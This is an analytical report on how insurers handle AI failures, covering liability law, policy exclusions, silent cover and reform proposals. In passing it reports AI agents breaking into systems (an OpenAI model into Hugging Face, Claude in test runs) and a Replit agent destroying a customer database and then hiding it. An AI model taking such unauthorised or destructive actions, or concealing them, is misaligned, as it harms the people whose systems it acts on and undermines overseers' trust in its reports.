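Insurers can build useful records of AI losses only if someone works out what went wrong in each case. Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI tool to prepare a client's tax return. The tool applies a tax relief that expired the year before, an employee files the return, and the client has to pay $300,000 in penalties and interest. The client demands the money from the firm, which makes a claim on its insurance. At least five things could have gone wrong, possibly several at once.

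| Possible cause | What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It received the current rules but did not apply them | The full input and output, and the model version |
| The data | The firm's document library still held last year's rules | The documents the tool retrieved that day |
| The prompt | The employee left out the tax year | The employee's exact words, and any standing instructions from the software supplier |
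| The firm's settings | The firm had switched off a review by a partner | A dated record of the settings |
| The employee | The employee filed the return without checking it | Approval records, and the firm's rules on checking |

### Why the evidence is hard to get

The firm has the approval records, the software supplier has the standing instructions, and the model's developer may be the only one who knows exactly which version ran, but the insurer has a contract only with the firm. An insurer investigating a $300,000 claim also has far less leverage than the coalition of 15 states that pressed OpenAI for answers after one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

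Asking the tool the same question once more proves little, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may well get the answer right the second time. An investigator has to repeat the question many times and compare error rates. If the model is wrong in 2% of runs before an update and 6% after it, about two-thirds of the later errors are due to the update ((6 − 2) ÷ 6). US civil courts generally ask whether a cause is more likely than not, so an update that more than doubles the error rate is a strong candidate for the cause.

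Measuring those rates takes many runs. With 100 runs of each version, the four-point difference has a margin of error of more than five points. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin falls below two points. The old version must also still be available, and someone must know that an update took place. Schneider and Szpruch note that generative AI systems have many parts that change often, so their behaviour can shift without warning. They consider agents even harder to investigate, because a small early error can carry through a chain of actions.

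An agent that records each step leaves good evidence of what it did, and it usually has no reason to hide its actions. Anthropic found three of Claude's break-ins by searching transcripts of its test runs. An insurer could search an agent's logs in the same way, but it may have nothing to search if the employee used a personal account or the supplier deletes logs after 30 days.

After a cyber breach, forensic investigators examine login records, malicious files and network traffic to learn how the intruder got in and what they took. Intruders sometimes delete this evidence, so cyber insurers also have to settle some claims with incomplete information. But they usually need to establish only that someone compromised the system, not why an employee fell for a fraudulent email. In the tax return example, everyone can see the wrong output, and the dispute is over what caused it.

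That reason matters less under some policies. If the firm's policy covers professional mistakes and doesn't exclude AI, it covers the wrong return whichever of the five causes led to it. The insurer needs to know the cause mainly to apply an AI exclusion, to recover money from the software supplier, or to set next year's price.

### Developer, deployer or user

The developer trained the model, the deployer (here the accounting firm) put it to work, and the user relied on its answer. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe four ways in which US law could make one of them pay:

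- Negligence requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Many AI failures have no known technical fix, so a claimant may struggle to name a precaution that would have worked.
- Products liability applies to commercial sellers of defective products. For software, the claimant usually has to point to a reasonable alternative design, and a company that provides AI as a service may escape this kind of liability altogether.
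- The law on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, makes people pay however careful they were. Weil and colleagues think most courts are unlikely to extend it to AI agents without some major event.
- Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. No court had applied it to an AI agent when they wrote. If one company trains a model, another turns it into an agent, a third sells it and a fourth uses it, it is unclear which of them would count as the employer.

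Weil and colleagues expected developers and providers to bear most of the liability when AI fails by itself. But according to the broker's report described in *Gallagher Re*, deployers have usually borne it, partly because suppliers' contracts cap what they owe. Suppose the tax software's contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, or $20,000. The accounting firm's insurer pays the client $300,000 and can recover at most $20,000 from the supplier, even if it proves the software was at fault. A forensic investigation isn't worth paying for if it costs more than that, so the insurer may never learn the cause.

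Developers can also argue that nobody should have relied on their product for expert advice. In a suit involving Nippon Life, OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". McGuireWoods' *Insurance Claims Deserve Better Than an Algorithm's Opinion* (2026) quotes this line as a warning to policyholders. If courts accept such arguments, professionals who use these tools will find it harder to shift the blame to developers.

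Unsettled law makes an insurer's total losses harder to predict. An insurer that expects 20 claims like this one each year expects to pay $6 million. If courts decided that developers must bear half of each loss, whatever their contracts say, the insurer would pay $3 million. Selling more policies would not narrow that range, because a single appeal ruling could change what the insurer owes on every claim.

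### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that the company claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The complaints also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims and could reach different answers.

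Eight U.S. states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). These claims may require much less proof of causation. To show that OpenAI misled the public, a state can rely on what the company said and knew, without explaining why ChatGPT gave a particular answer. People who sue over their own injuries, as four private plaintiffs did on the same day, have to show that the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI says it has introduced protections such as parental controls and will work with the states on policy.

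The amount at stake is very uncertain. The eight states suing OpenAI want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The fines would total at most $400,000 if each of the eight courts found one violation, but could reach $5 billion if the courts together counted one for each of 100,000 users.

Social media cases give some idea of the possible scale of liability. The Next Web (2026) reports that juries awarded a combined $381 million against Meta and Google in March 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta later settled over children's safety for $18 billion. Those cases were about different products, so they are not a forecast. But The Next Web adds that courts have refused to give chatbots the Section 230 legal shield that protected social media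 companies for decades. CSIS puts OpenAI's insurance at roughly $300 million, less than the March verdicts alone.

### The Oxford liability proposals

In a report published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Weil and colleagues call for stronger liability for AI agents and AI-related cyber risks. They propose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. They also propose compulsory insurance, because many AI start-ups could not afford large damages. They suggest more lenient rules for self-driving cars, because holding manufacturers to a higher standard than human drivers could delay cars that save lives.

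Their most unusual proposal is to award punitive damages for near misses. In their example, an AI agent causes $50,000 of damage and creates a 0.001% risk of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The victim would receive $50,000 in compensation and $50 million in punitive damages (0.001% of $5 trillion). This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. But an insurer covering such awards would have to predict what probability a court will assign to a disaster that never happened. If the court's estimate were ten times lower or higher, the punitive damages would be $5 million or $500 million, so the proposal could make developers' liability harder to insure.

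A research company linked to the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa funded the report, and several of its authors work for the two companies. They acknowledge that the reforms would increase demand for insurance.

Legislators have made little progress on these ideas since 2024. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, urged California's advisers to recognise that companies probably won't bear the cost of their risks through insurance unless they are also liable. A Rhode Island bill, which Weil supported in its 2025 version, would impose some of this liability. *H 8052* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026) would make a developer pay, however careful it had been, when its AI does something that would be negligent or deliberately wrong if a person did it. The developer would not be liable if the user, or a company that had modified the system, was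 at fault, or if the AI had met the standard expected of a human doing the same job. A Senate committee recommended holding the 2025 version for further study (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*), and the House bill had the same result in March 2026 (BillTrack50).

Under the bill, an insurer would still have to find the cause of a loss. In the tax case, the developer would owe nothing if the employee had negligently failed to check the return, so the two sides would still argue about who did what.

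The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed the bill, arguing that a model's original developer can see little or nothing of how others use it. Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology industry group TechNet, argued that holding developers liable however careful they are removes their incentive to invest in safety. The coalition's objection is stronger, because a developer that pays for every injury still saves money by preventing one, unless an insurer pays instead and charges careful and careless developers the same. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* finds that a provider with full insurance and no liability of its own would spend too little on safety.

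Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, concludes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it made AI safer. Many scholars favour strict liability because AI is too opaque for victims to prove fault. But Geistfeld points out that victims often already have their own cover, such as health insurance. The developer's liability insurance then duplicates it, and customers pay for both through higher prices. His argument is strongest for physical injuries, whereas the accounting firm's client probably has no insurance of its own against tax penalties.

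The European Union has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let consumers sue over AI harms, according to Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms*. US states keep proposing new rights to sue, for example over sexual deepfakes, and *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* finds it unclear whether the federal government can override such laws by executive order. An insurer selling a policy today may therefore have to settle claims under laws that do not exist yet.

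### When nobody notices for months

Suppose instead that the tax tool got gradually worse for 18 months before any client complained. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Help Net Security asks David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps companies recover money from insurers, about a similar case. Some liability policies cover accidents that happen during the policy period, however late the claim arrives. Errors and omissions policies are typically "claims-made", meaning they cover claims that arrive during the period, even if the mistake came earlier. A firm with a claims-made policy may therefore not have to prove when its AI began to fail.

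The date matters again if the policy has a retroactive date, which excludes earlier mistakes. If the decline began in January and the retroactive date is 1 July, the insurer can argue that the error dates from January and that the policy covers none of the loss. The firm can reply that each wrong return after July was a new error. Investigators can usually try to date the first intrusion in a breach, but a gradual decline may have no clear beginning. Halbreich also warns that after a merger, the old and new policies may each exclude a claim that involves conduct both before and after the deal.

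The next dispute is over how many claims there are. Policies commonly treat related errors as one claim, but they define "related" differently. Suppose 40 clients complain in the same year, and the policy has the firm pay the first $50,000 of each claim and the insurer then pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million in total.

| Loss per client | Insurer pays if there are 40 claims | Insurer pays if there is one claim |
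|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $0 | $1 million |
| $100,000 | $2 million | $1 million |

The firm wants small losses treated as one claim and the insurer wants them treated as 40, but their preferences reverse when the losses are larger. Neither knows which it will prefer until a loss occurs, so both have reason to agree beforehand on what counts as one claim.

If new complaints relate to one from an earlier year, they may fall under that year's policy. Halbreich notes that this can help a firm whose insurer has since narrowed its AI cover. It can also leave the firm without cover if earlier claims have used up that policy's limit, or if the firm failed to report the first complaint in time.

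### Telling careful firms from careless ones

Good checking would have caught the expired tax relief, so before an insurer sells a firm a policy, it wants to know how carefully the firm checks. Suppose half of firms are careful and have expected AI losses of $5,000 a year, while the other half are careless and have expected losses of $20,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $12,500, leaving expenses aside. If careful firms will pay at most $8,000, they leave, and the price for the rest rises to $20,000. This is adverse selection, and it prevents sales that would benefit both sides, since careful firms would pay up to $8,000 for cover that costs the insurer $5,000.

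An audit can prevent this, but only if it is accurate enough. If it grades each firm correctly with probability a, the average expected loss among firms graded careful is:

$5,000 × a + $20,000 × (1 − a)

At 70% accuracy this comes to $9,500, so careful firms still leave. At 80% it is exactly $8,000, which leaves nothing for expenses. At 90% it is $6,500, which leaves up to $1,500 per firm for the audit and the insurer's other costs.

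Questionnaires may not meet that standard. CSIS calls the insurer's lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring generative AI, because insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether the controls it describes exist. Beazley now asks structured questions about AI governance before offering cover. But Halbreich sensibly advises buyers that a risk manager can vouch for a company's policies more easily than for whether staff follow them, so the insurer learns the rules but not how carefully people work. An auditor could test the work directly, for example by slipping 50 faulty returns into the accountants' workload and counting how many they catch.

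Even a perfect audit shows only how careful a firm was on the day of the audit. Suppose the careful firm spends $10,000 a year on checking, which lowers its expected loss from $20,000 to $5,000. Once it has full insurance at a fixed price, it can stop checking and keep the $10,000. If it bore 20% of every loss, stopping would still save it money, because it would add only $3,000 a year to the firm's expected losses. The firm would have to bear two-thirds of every loss before checking saved as much as it cost, and few firms would want a policy like that.

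This moral hazard occurs even in mature markets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a 2004 study that found strong evidence of it in car insurance. Once insured, the firm might also give its AI agent riskier work. An insurer that could read the agent's logs during the year would notice both changes, but firms may not want to keep detailed logs that a claimant's lawyers could use against them.

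Cyber insurers can partly check how careful a customer is by scanning its internet-facing systems for some weaknesses, without relying on its answers. But no outside scan can show whether an accountant reads an AI's draft before filing it. Some evidence also suggests that cyber insurers reward care. Weil and colleagues cite a 2024 healthcare study in which organisations that followed a standard US security framework had smaller premium increases. However, industry interviews by Currat and colleagues suggest that improvements beyond the minimum bring little or no reward. Both findings could be true if insurers mostly sort firms into acceptable and unacceptable.

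Such rough sorting can be enough when buyers don't differ too much. If careless firms in the example expected to lose $10,000 instead of $20,000, one price of $7,500 would suit everybody, and the insurer would not need an audit. AI insurers therefore need to know how much more money careless users lose than careful users doing the same work. They can ask whether an AI system drafts emails or makes payments and charge accordingly, but how well people check its work is much harder to see.

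## Which AI failures existing policies cover, leave unclear or exclude

An insurer that can't see how carefully its customers use AI still has to decide how its policies treat AI losses. It can offer affirmative cover, which expressly lists an AI loss as covered, or add an exclusion for AI losses. If it leaves the old wording unchanged, the policy may have to pay for AI losses that nobody considered when writing it. Insurers call this silent AI, after the silent cyber cover that proved expensive in the NotPetya cyberattack.

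Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that silent AI can be harder to sort out than silent cyber. Disputes over silent cyber were usually about whether a cyber event had caused some other loss, such as damage to a factory. With silent AI, the insurer and policyholder may also disagree about whether the AI caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or was only part of the background.

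### One mistake under five kinds of policy

Suppose a company sells boilers online through an AI agent bought from a software supplier. Nobody attacks the agent and its software doesn't crash, but for a month it tells customers that the price includes installation, which costs $250 extra. Before anyone notices, 4,000 customers buy boilers on those terms, so the promised installations are worth $1 million.

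The company can keep the promise and lose $1 million, or refuse and face claims like the one Jake Moffatt brought against Air Canada. Liability insurance helps only with the second choice, because it pays for claims that other people bring. It generally does not reimburse a company for giving customers a better deal than it intended.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Would it pay the customers' claims? |
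|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacks, breaches and breakdowns | Probably not, because nobody compromised a system or its data |
| Errors and omissions | Financial harm from a faulty service | Possibly, if the company has such a policy and a price quote counts as part of its service |
| General liability | Injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel | No, because the customers lost only money |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers | No, though it might pay if shareholders sued the managers over the loss |
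| Standalone AI | The AI losses it lists | Probably, if the list includes financial loss from false AI statements |

Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, rates cyber insurance as the strongest existing cover for AI risks, but finds that it rarely pays for losses from an AI system's own actions unless a security failure clearly led to them. The boiler company, for example, would have a stronger claim if a hacker had altered the agent's price list.

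Errors and omissions insurance fits best among the older policies, but insurers design it mainly for firms that sell advice, services or software, so a company that sells boilers may not have it. The software supplier probably does, so the boiler company could claim against the supplier, up to any cap in their contract.

Some errors and omissions policies also exclude wrong descriptions of prices, and the standard US general liability form has a similar exclusion for advertising. These exclusions would apply equally if an employee had typed the wrong price into the website, so they are not evidence that AI failures are unusually hard to insure. Better evidence would be a loss that insurers cover when a person causes it but not when an AI system does.

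A standalone AI policy is the most likely of the five to pay the company. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes one from Testudo, a start-up that sells cover through Lloyd's. The policy's listed cover includes third parties' financial losses from misstatements in AI outputs, which closely matches the customers' claims. But each customer lost only $250. If the company has to bear the first $10,000 of every claim, the policy pays nothing unless all 4,000 complaints count as a single claim.

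Whether a performance guarantee like Munich Re's pays depends instead on the agent's error rate. If the agent handled 200,000 conversations that year, 4,000 wrong quotes would be an error rate of 2%, which would breach a guarantee that the rate stays below 1%. If it handled a million, the rate would be 0.4% and the policy would pay nothing, although the company would have lost the same amount.

### The exclusions of January 2026

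US general liability insurers can now cover some losses when people cause them but exclude the same losses when AI does. Most of the standard wording for these policies comes from ISO, part of the insurance data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three endorsements (amendments to a policy) that insurers can choose to add. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them. In these policies, "personal and advertising injury" covers wrongs such as libel and some copyright infringement in advertisements.

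| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Excludes injury and property damage from generative AI? | Excludes personal and advertising injury from generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Yes | Yes |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | No | Yes |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products sold and work completed | Yes | No |

Suppose the boiler agent wrongly tells a customer to seal an air vent, and carbon monoxide poisons the family. A general liability policy would normally cover the family's claim if an employee had given that advice. With CG 40 47 attached, the policy would not cover the claim when the advice came from the agent. CG 40 48 would leave this claim covered, but would exclude claims that arose because the agent falsely told customers that a rival's boilers explode.

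Kenneally found general liability insurance useful for AI only where the harm was physical, and recommended clarifying the cover for such harm. CG 40 47 lets insurers remove that cover. This is evidence that some insurers consider AI harder to insure than human error, but it doesn't show that AI is harder to insure than cyber risk, because insurers also exclude cyber losses from their ordinary policies.

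How much the endorsements exclude depends on two phrases. They define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies, but lawyers could argue over whether a model that only scores loan applicants does. The second phrase excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. If a warehouse worker follows instructions that a manager drafted with AI and drops a boiler on a visitor's foot, the injury arose out of generative AI on a broad reading. A presenter quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warned that the result could be "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role".

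Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted the endorsements. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know the number. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, which sells the cover that the endorsements remove, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them, which she took as a sign of future adoption. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers had already moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. Verisk also plans similar options for farm policies and for the package policies that small businesses buy, according to its *2025 Year in Review*.

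Lam defends exclusions by arguing that they keep insurers in the market, because an insurer that cannot exclude a risk it doesn't understand may refuse to insure the customer at all. That is plausible for a company whose whole business depends on AI, but less so for a boiler seller with one chatbot, since few insurers would give up the premium for its other risks. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". McMullin also expects competition to restrain insurers, because a policy with a sweeping AI exclusion is hard to sell to businesses that use AI everywhere. Some insurers may cover the risk for an extra premium instead.

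The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone furthest, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for claims over any use, development or deployment of AI, including claims that a policyholder failed to notice someone else's AI-generated content. In the boiler example, it would remove any errors and omissions cover for the wrong quotes and any directors' liability cover for a shareholder suit about them.

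The exclusion changes little for a manager who knowingly exaggerates what the company's AI can do. Leung and colleagues point out that liability insurance has never covered deliberate lies, so that manager would have had trouble claiming anyway. But according to Hinton, the exclusion also applies to a manager who honestly fails to disclose enough about the company's use of AI. Directors' insurance exists largely to cover honest mistakes like that. It is unsettled whether courts will enforce such wording in full, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays a warning that it could leave some policyholders with cover worth almost nothing.

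### What RAND found in the filings

Berkley's approach is not typical. For their RAND study, Romanosky and Robinson also read the policy wording that insurers had submitted through SERFF, the online system that US state regulators use. They sorted insurers into three groups, which Hinton describes:

- Insurers that exclude AI losses, such as Berkley.
- Insurers that expressly cover some AI losses, such as Munich Re, AXA XL, Coalition and specialists including Armilla and AIUC.
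- Insurers whose policies do neither. This is the largest group.

An insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy. Romanosky and Robinson identified directly from the filings which insurers exclude AI, but inferred the silent group by elimination, so its exact size is uncertain. They found no standalone AI policies in the filings, but some may still have been on sale, because specialist insurers can sell through the "surplus lines" market, where they generally don't have to file their wording. Leung and colleagues note that several AI products are surplus lines policies, whose buyers may have less protection if the insurer goes bankrupt.

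Romanosky and Robinson conclude that when a policy is silent on AI, cover remains possible but disputes are more likely. Suppose a policyholder has a $1 million AI loss under a silent policy, the chance that a court will order payment is 50%, and each side spends $150,000 on lawyers. On average, the policyholder ends up with $350,000 and the insurer pays $650,000, with the $300,000 difference going to the lawyers. A clear exclusion would have saved both sides their legal fees, and the policyholder would have known in advance to look for cover elsewhere.

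The insurer may also have charged nothing for the risk. A July 2026 report by AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover and calls it "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The exact share is uncertain because insurers often haven't noticed the risk, so any estimate must rest on assumptions. AIUC also sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as part of a campaign to promote new products.

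The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that several kinds of silent liability insurance already cover AI liability, and that fears about its insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect affirmative cover to grow as cyber insurance did. They call cyber insurance a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone, which is closer to the worldwide total, but their argument does not depend on the figure.

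Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about many ordinary claims. If an accountant's policy covers professional mistakes and doesn't mention AI, an insurer would struggle to argue that a mistake isn't covered because the accountant used AI. But this silent cover lasts only until the insurer changes the wording, usually at the next annual renewal, and the exclusions show how quickly a company could lose it.

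### Clarification in cyber policies

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, an approach Reuters described in August 2026. Hinton (2026) reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that Beazley confirmed in September that its cyber and technology errors and omissions policies expressly address attacks that use AI. AI exclusions were spreading faster outside cyber policies than inside them.

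These clarifications help a company whose attacker uses AI to write malware or imitate its chief executive. They do little for the boiler company, because its wrong quote didn't result from an attack. Cyber insurers seem comfortable with AI as a new way to cause a familiar loss. That is consistent with the study's claim, which is about AI failures, including many that involve no attack.

In September 2026 AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM published four scenarios for AI losses: a payment fraud using deepfakes, a data breach involving AI, a faulty AI output that costs a third party money, and an outage at an important AI provider. They said that each involves different policies, but did not name them. Cyber or crime insurers are familiar with the fraud, the breach and the outage, though they do not always pay for them. The faulty output is the only one of the four that is always an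 AI failure, and it has no obvious place in a cyber policy.

### Two attempts to map the cover

Leung and colleagues tried to show the whole market at once. They listed 55 AI threats, from invented facts to stolen models, and 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older types of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently judged how each item treats each threat, using insurers' public material, regulatory filings and press reports. They discussed disagreements, and settled any that remained on the more cautious answer. The result is a grid of 1,430 cells:

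| Position | Cells | Share of cells with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not relevant, or too little evidence | 969 | – |

The grid does not show that insurers cover about half of all AI risks. The researchers included more than half of its 26 items because those products cover AI, so affirmative answers were likely to be common. The grid also gives a start-up's new policy the same weight as standard cyber insurance, which far more companies buy. Four products, from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, supply 137 of the 243 affirmative cells. Berkley's absolute exclusion and a group of exclusions for architects, engineers and other design professionals account for 72 of the 91 cells marked as exclusions.

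The count also relies on insurers' marketing. If an insurer's website says that a product covers hallucinations, the researchers mark it as affirmative without having seen the contract. They acknowledge that their total is therefore an upper limit. They mark Coalition's cyber endorsement as covering hallucinations, but RAND found that an endorsement Coalition introduced in 2024 dealt with security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, and was narrower than general cover for faulty AI outputs.

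Nine items expressly cover intellectual property infringement and eight cover hallucinations, but none covers "shadow AI" (employees using AI tools without approval). The researchers also assessed threats against six insurability criteria, a shortened version of Berliner's list. Hallucinations and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) met all six. A failure of a shared foundation model did not meet them all because losses would not be independent, the maximum loss would have no clear limit, and few customers would pay the premium needed.

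If these ratings are right, the study's claim is too broad, because it would apply to only some AI failures. But the rating for hallucinations is generous. It rests partly on the fact that several insurers already quote a price, which shows that they are willing to sell cover but not that the price is right. Armilla and AIUC had been selling this cover for less than two years, and none of the affirmative products had a published record of how its claims develop over time.

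In a companion paper, the same team compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents and found little connection between what products cover and what goes wrong. Seven products covered model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Companies rarely announce that a model has become less accurate, so the absence of drift from the incidents may reflect what gets reported more than the actual risk.

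Kenneally's mapping compares seven types of existing policy with 15 AI risks, using expert judgement instead of claims data. In this mapping, cyber insurance covers data breaches, security weaknesses and technical failures well, but covers discrimination, harmful outputs and an AI system's independent actions poorly. As an example of an independent action, Kenneally cites a 2025 incident in which an AI agent on the coding platform Replit destroyed a customer's database and then tried to hide what it had done. No intruder was involved, so a policy that pays only after a security failure would not have covered the loss.

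Kenneally also compared the 15 threats with 11 security measures that cyber insurers commonly require, and estimated that the measures leave about 78% of the risk unaddressed on average. The figure is a judgement, but the reasoning is sound. Multifactor authentication, for example, keeps intruders out but doesn't stop an AI agent from misquoting a price. A cyber insurer whose old policy wording happens to cover AI failures would therefore pay for losses that its usual security requirements do little to prevent.

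In both mappings, the largest coverage gaps are for harm that AI causes without a security failure. The mappings are not fully independent, because they use some of the same lists of AI threats, but the boiler example and the AXA XL scenarios point to the same conclusion.

### Affirmative products on sale

Companies can fill some of these gaps by buying extra cover. The table gives examples, based mainly on the catalogue by Leung and colleagues.

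| Product | Main cover | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | AI that performs worse than guaranteed | 2018 |
| AXA XL's generative AI endorsement | Poisoned training data, misuse of data rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for firms that build their own AI applications | October 2024 |
| Armilla's AI liability policy | Model errors and agent failures | April 2025 |
| AIUC's AI liability policy | Hallucinations, intellectual property infringement and data leaks by AI agents | July 2025 |
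| Coalition's deepfake endorsement | The cost of responding to a deepfake | December 2025 |
| Testudo's AI liability policy | Financial loss, injury and other harm from generative AI outputs | January 2026 |
| HSB's AI liability policy | AI liability for small and medium-sized businesses | March 2026 |

In autumn 2026 the Chinese insurer PICC announced cover for AI applications too.

Conditions differ between insurers, so buyers have to read them closely. AIUC ties its policy to an audit against its own standard. Testudo planned to skip lengthy audits, but would not insure companies that develop AI or adapt foundation models to build products, on the grounds that technology errors and omissions insurance already covers them. An insurer with an exclusion like Berkley's would dispute that it does. A developer could therefore find that each insurer expects the other kind of policy to pay.

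Many of the specialists are agencies that sell and manage policies while other insurers, often at Lloyd's, bear the losses. This lets the agencies launch products quickly, but the cover lasts only as long as those insurers keep backing it, and a few expensive claims could make them stop.

Standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS. These ranges are too wide to show whether AI cover is more expensive than cyber cover. A $200,000 premium would be 0.4% of a $50 million limit but 4% of a $5 million one, and either percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the policy excludes and how the buyer uses AI. A company that already has cyber insurance still has to pay an additional premium to insure against AI failures that its existing policies do not cover.

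The limits are better evidence. Large American companies buy about $120 million of cyber cover on average, more than twice the largest AI limit. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because companies usually reach such totals by combining policies from several insurers and could try to do the same with AI. Limits were also low in the early years of cyber insurance, so the gap supports the study's claim more for today's market than for the long run.

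The argument that AI cover is unavailable is much weaker, because insurers have been adding AI products as well as exclusions. CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal", and that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. It cites the Geneva Association's ratings, under which generative AI fails three of Berliner's nine criteria and strains five more. But most small and medium-sized companies use computers without cyber insurance. CSIS's argument is more convincing for a hospital or a government contractor, whose partners may insist on proof of insurance before signing a contract.

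Existing policies seem to leave some losses uncovered. Leung and colleagues found several exclusions for employees' unapproved use of AI and no product that expressly covers it. They also found no product that would protect insurers against claims from many customers at once after a foundation model fails. An individual customer might still be able to claim for its own share of such a loss, but the wording of policies from AIUC, the Lloyd's insurer Apollo and ordinary cyber insurers doesn't clearly address this.

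## Proposals for making AI failures easier to insure

Gregory Allen's September 2026 paper for CSIS sets out the broadest plan for closing the gaps that existing policies leave. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, and regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. AIG obtained permission but says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Allen blames insurers' retreat from AI coverage mainly on their lack of information about their customers' AI, and expects the other obstacles to become easier to remove once insurers have that information.

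CSIS also argues that AI has no typical loss from which to set a premium, citing cases that range from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. This range is a better argument for separating kinds of AI loss than for calling AI uninsurable, because the cases include a wrong answer, a deepfake fraud and a dispute over pirated books. Insurers price human mistakes, frauds and copyright disputes separately, and those losses would vary just as widely if they were priced together.

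The paper makes four recommendations, each based on an existing institution:

| Recommendation | Model | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A national database of AI incidents | Aviation's confidential safety reports | Few past losses |
| A federal-state working group on AI exclusions | The state insurance regulators' association, which can already convene its members | Unclear or overly broad wording |
| A government backstop for the largest losses | The Price-Anderson Act on nuclear accidents | Many losses at once |
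| Licensed bodies that verify AI systems | The SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits liability for anti-terrorism products that pass government vetting | Hidden differences between buyers |

The working group would advise on how broad exclusions should be and identify the losses that businesses cannot insure. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber risk. The deadline would end silent cover, but it would not make any loss easier to price, and some companies would learn that they had no cover for AI losses.

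### Sharing incident reports

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and people who report get some protection from penalties. They file tens of thousands of reports a year.

CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to run a similar database for AI. Most reporting would be voluntary, but a new law would require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The law would also keep these reports out of lawsuits and freedom of information requests. This would encourage companies to be candid, but a patient harmed by a medical AI could not use the hospital's report as evidence.

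*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report led by AIUC, points out that insurers could pool claims data under existing US antitrust law. They have been slow to do so because each hopes its own data will help it set better prices. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021. The report also acknowledges evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information, so it recommends that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents.

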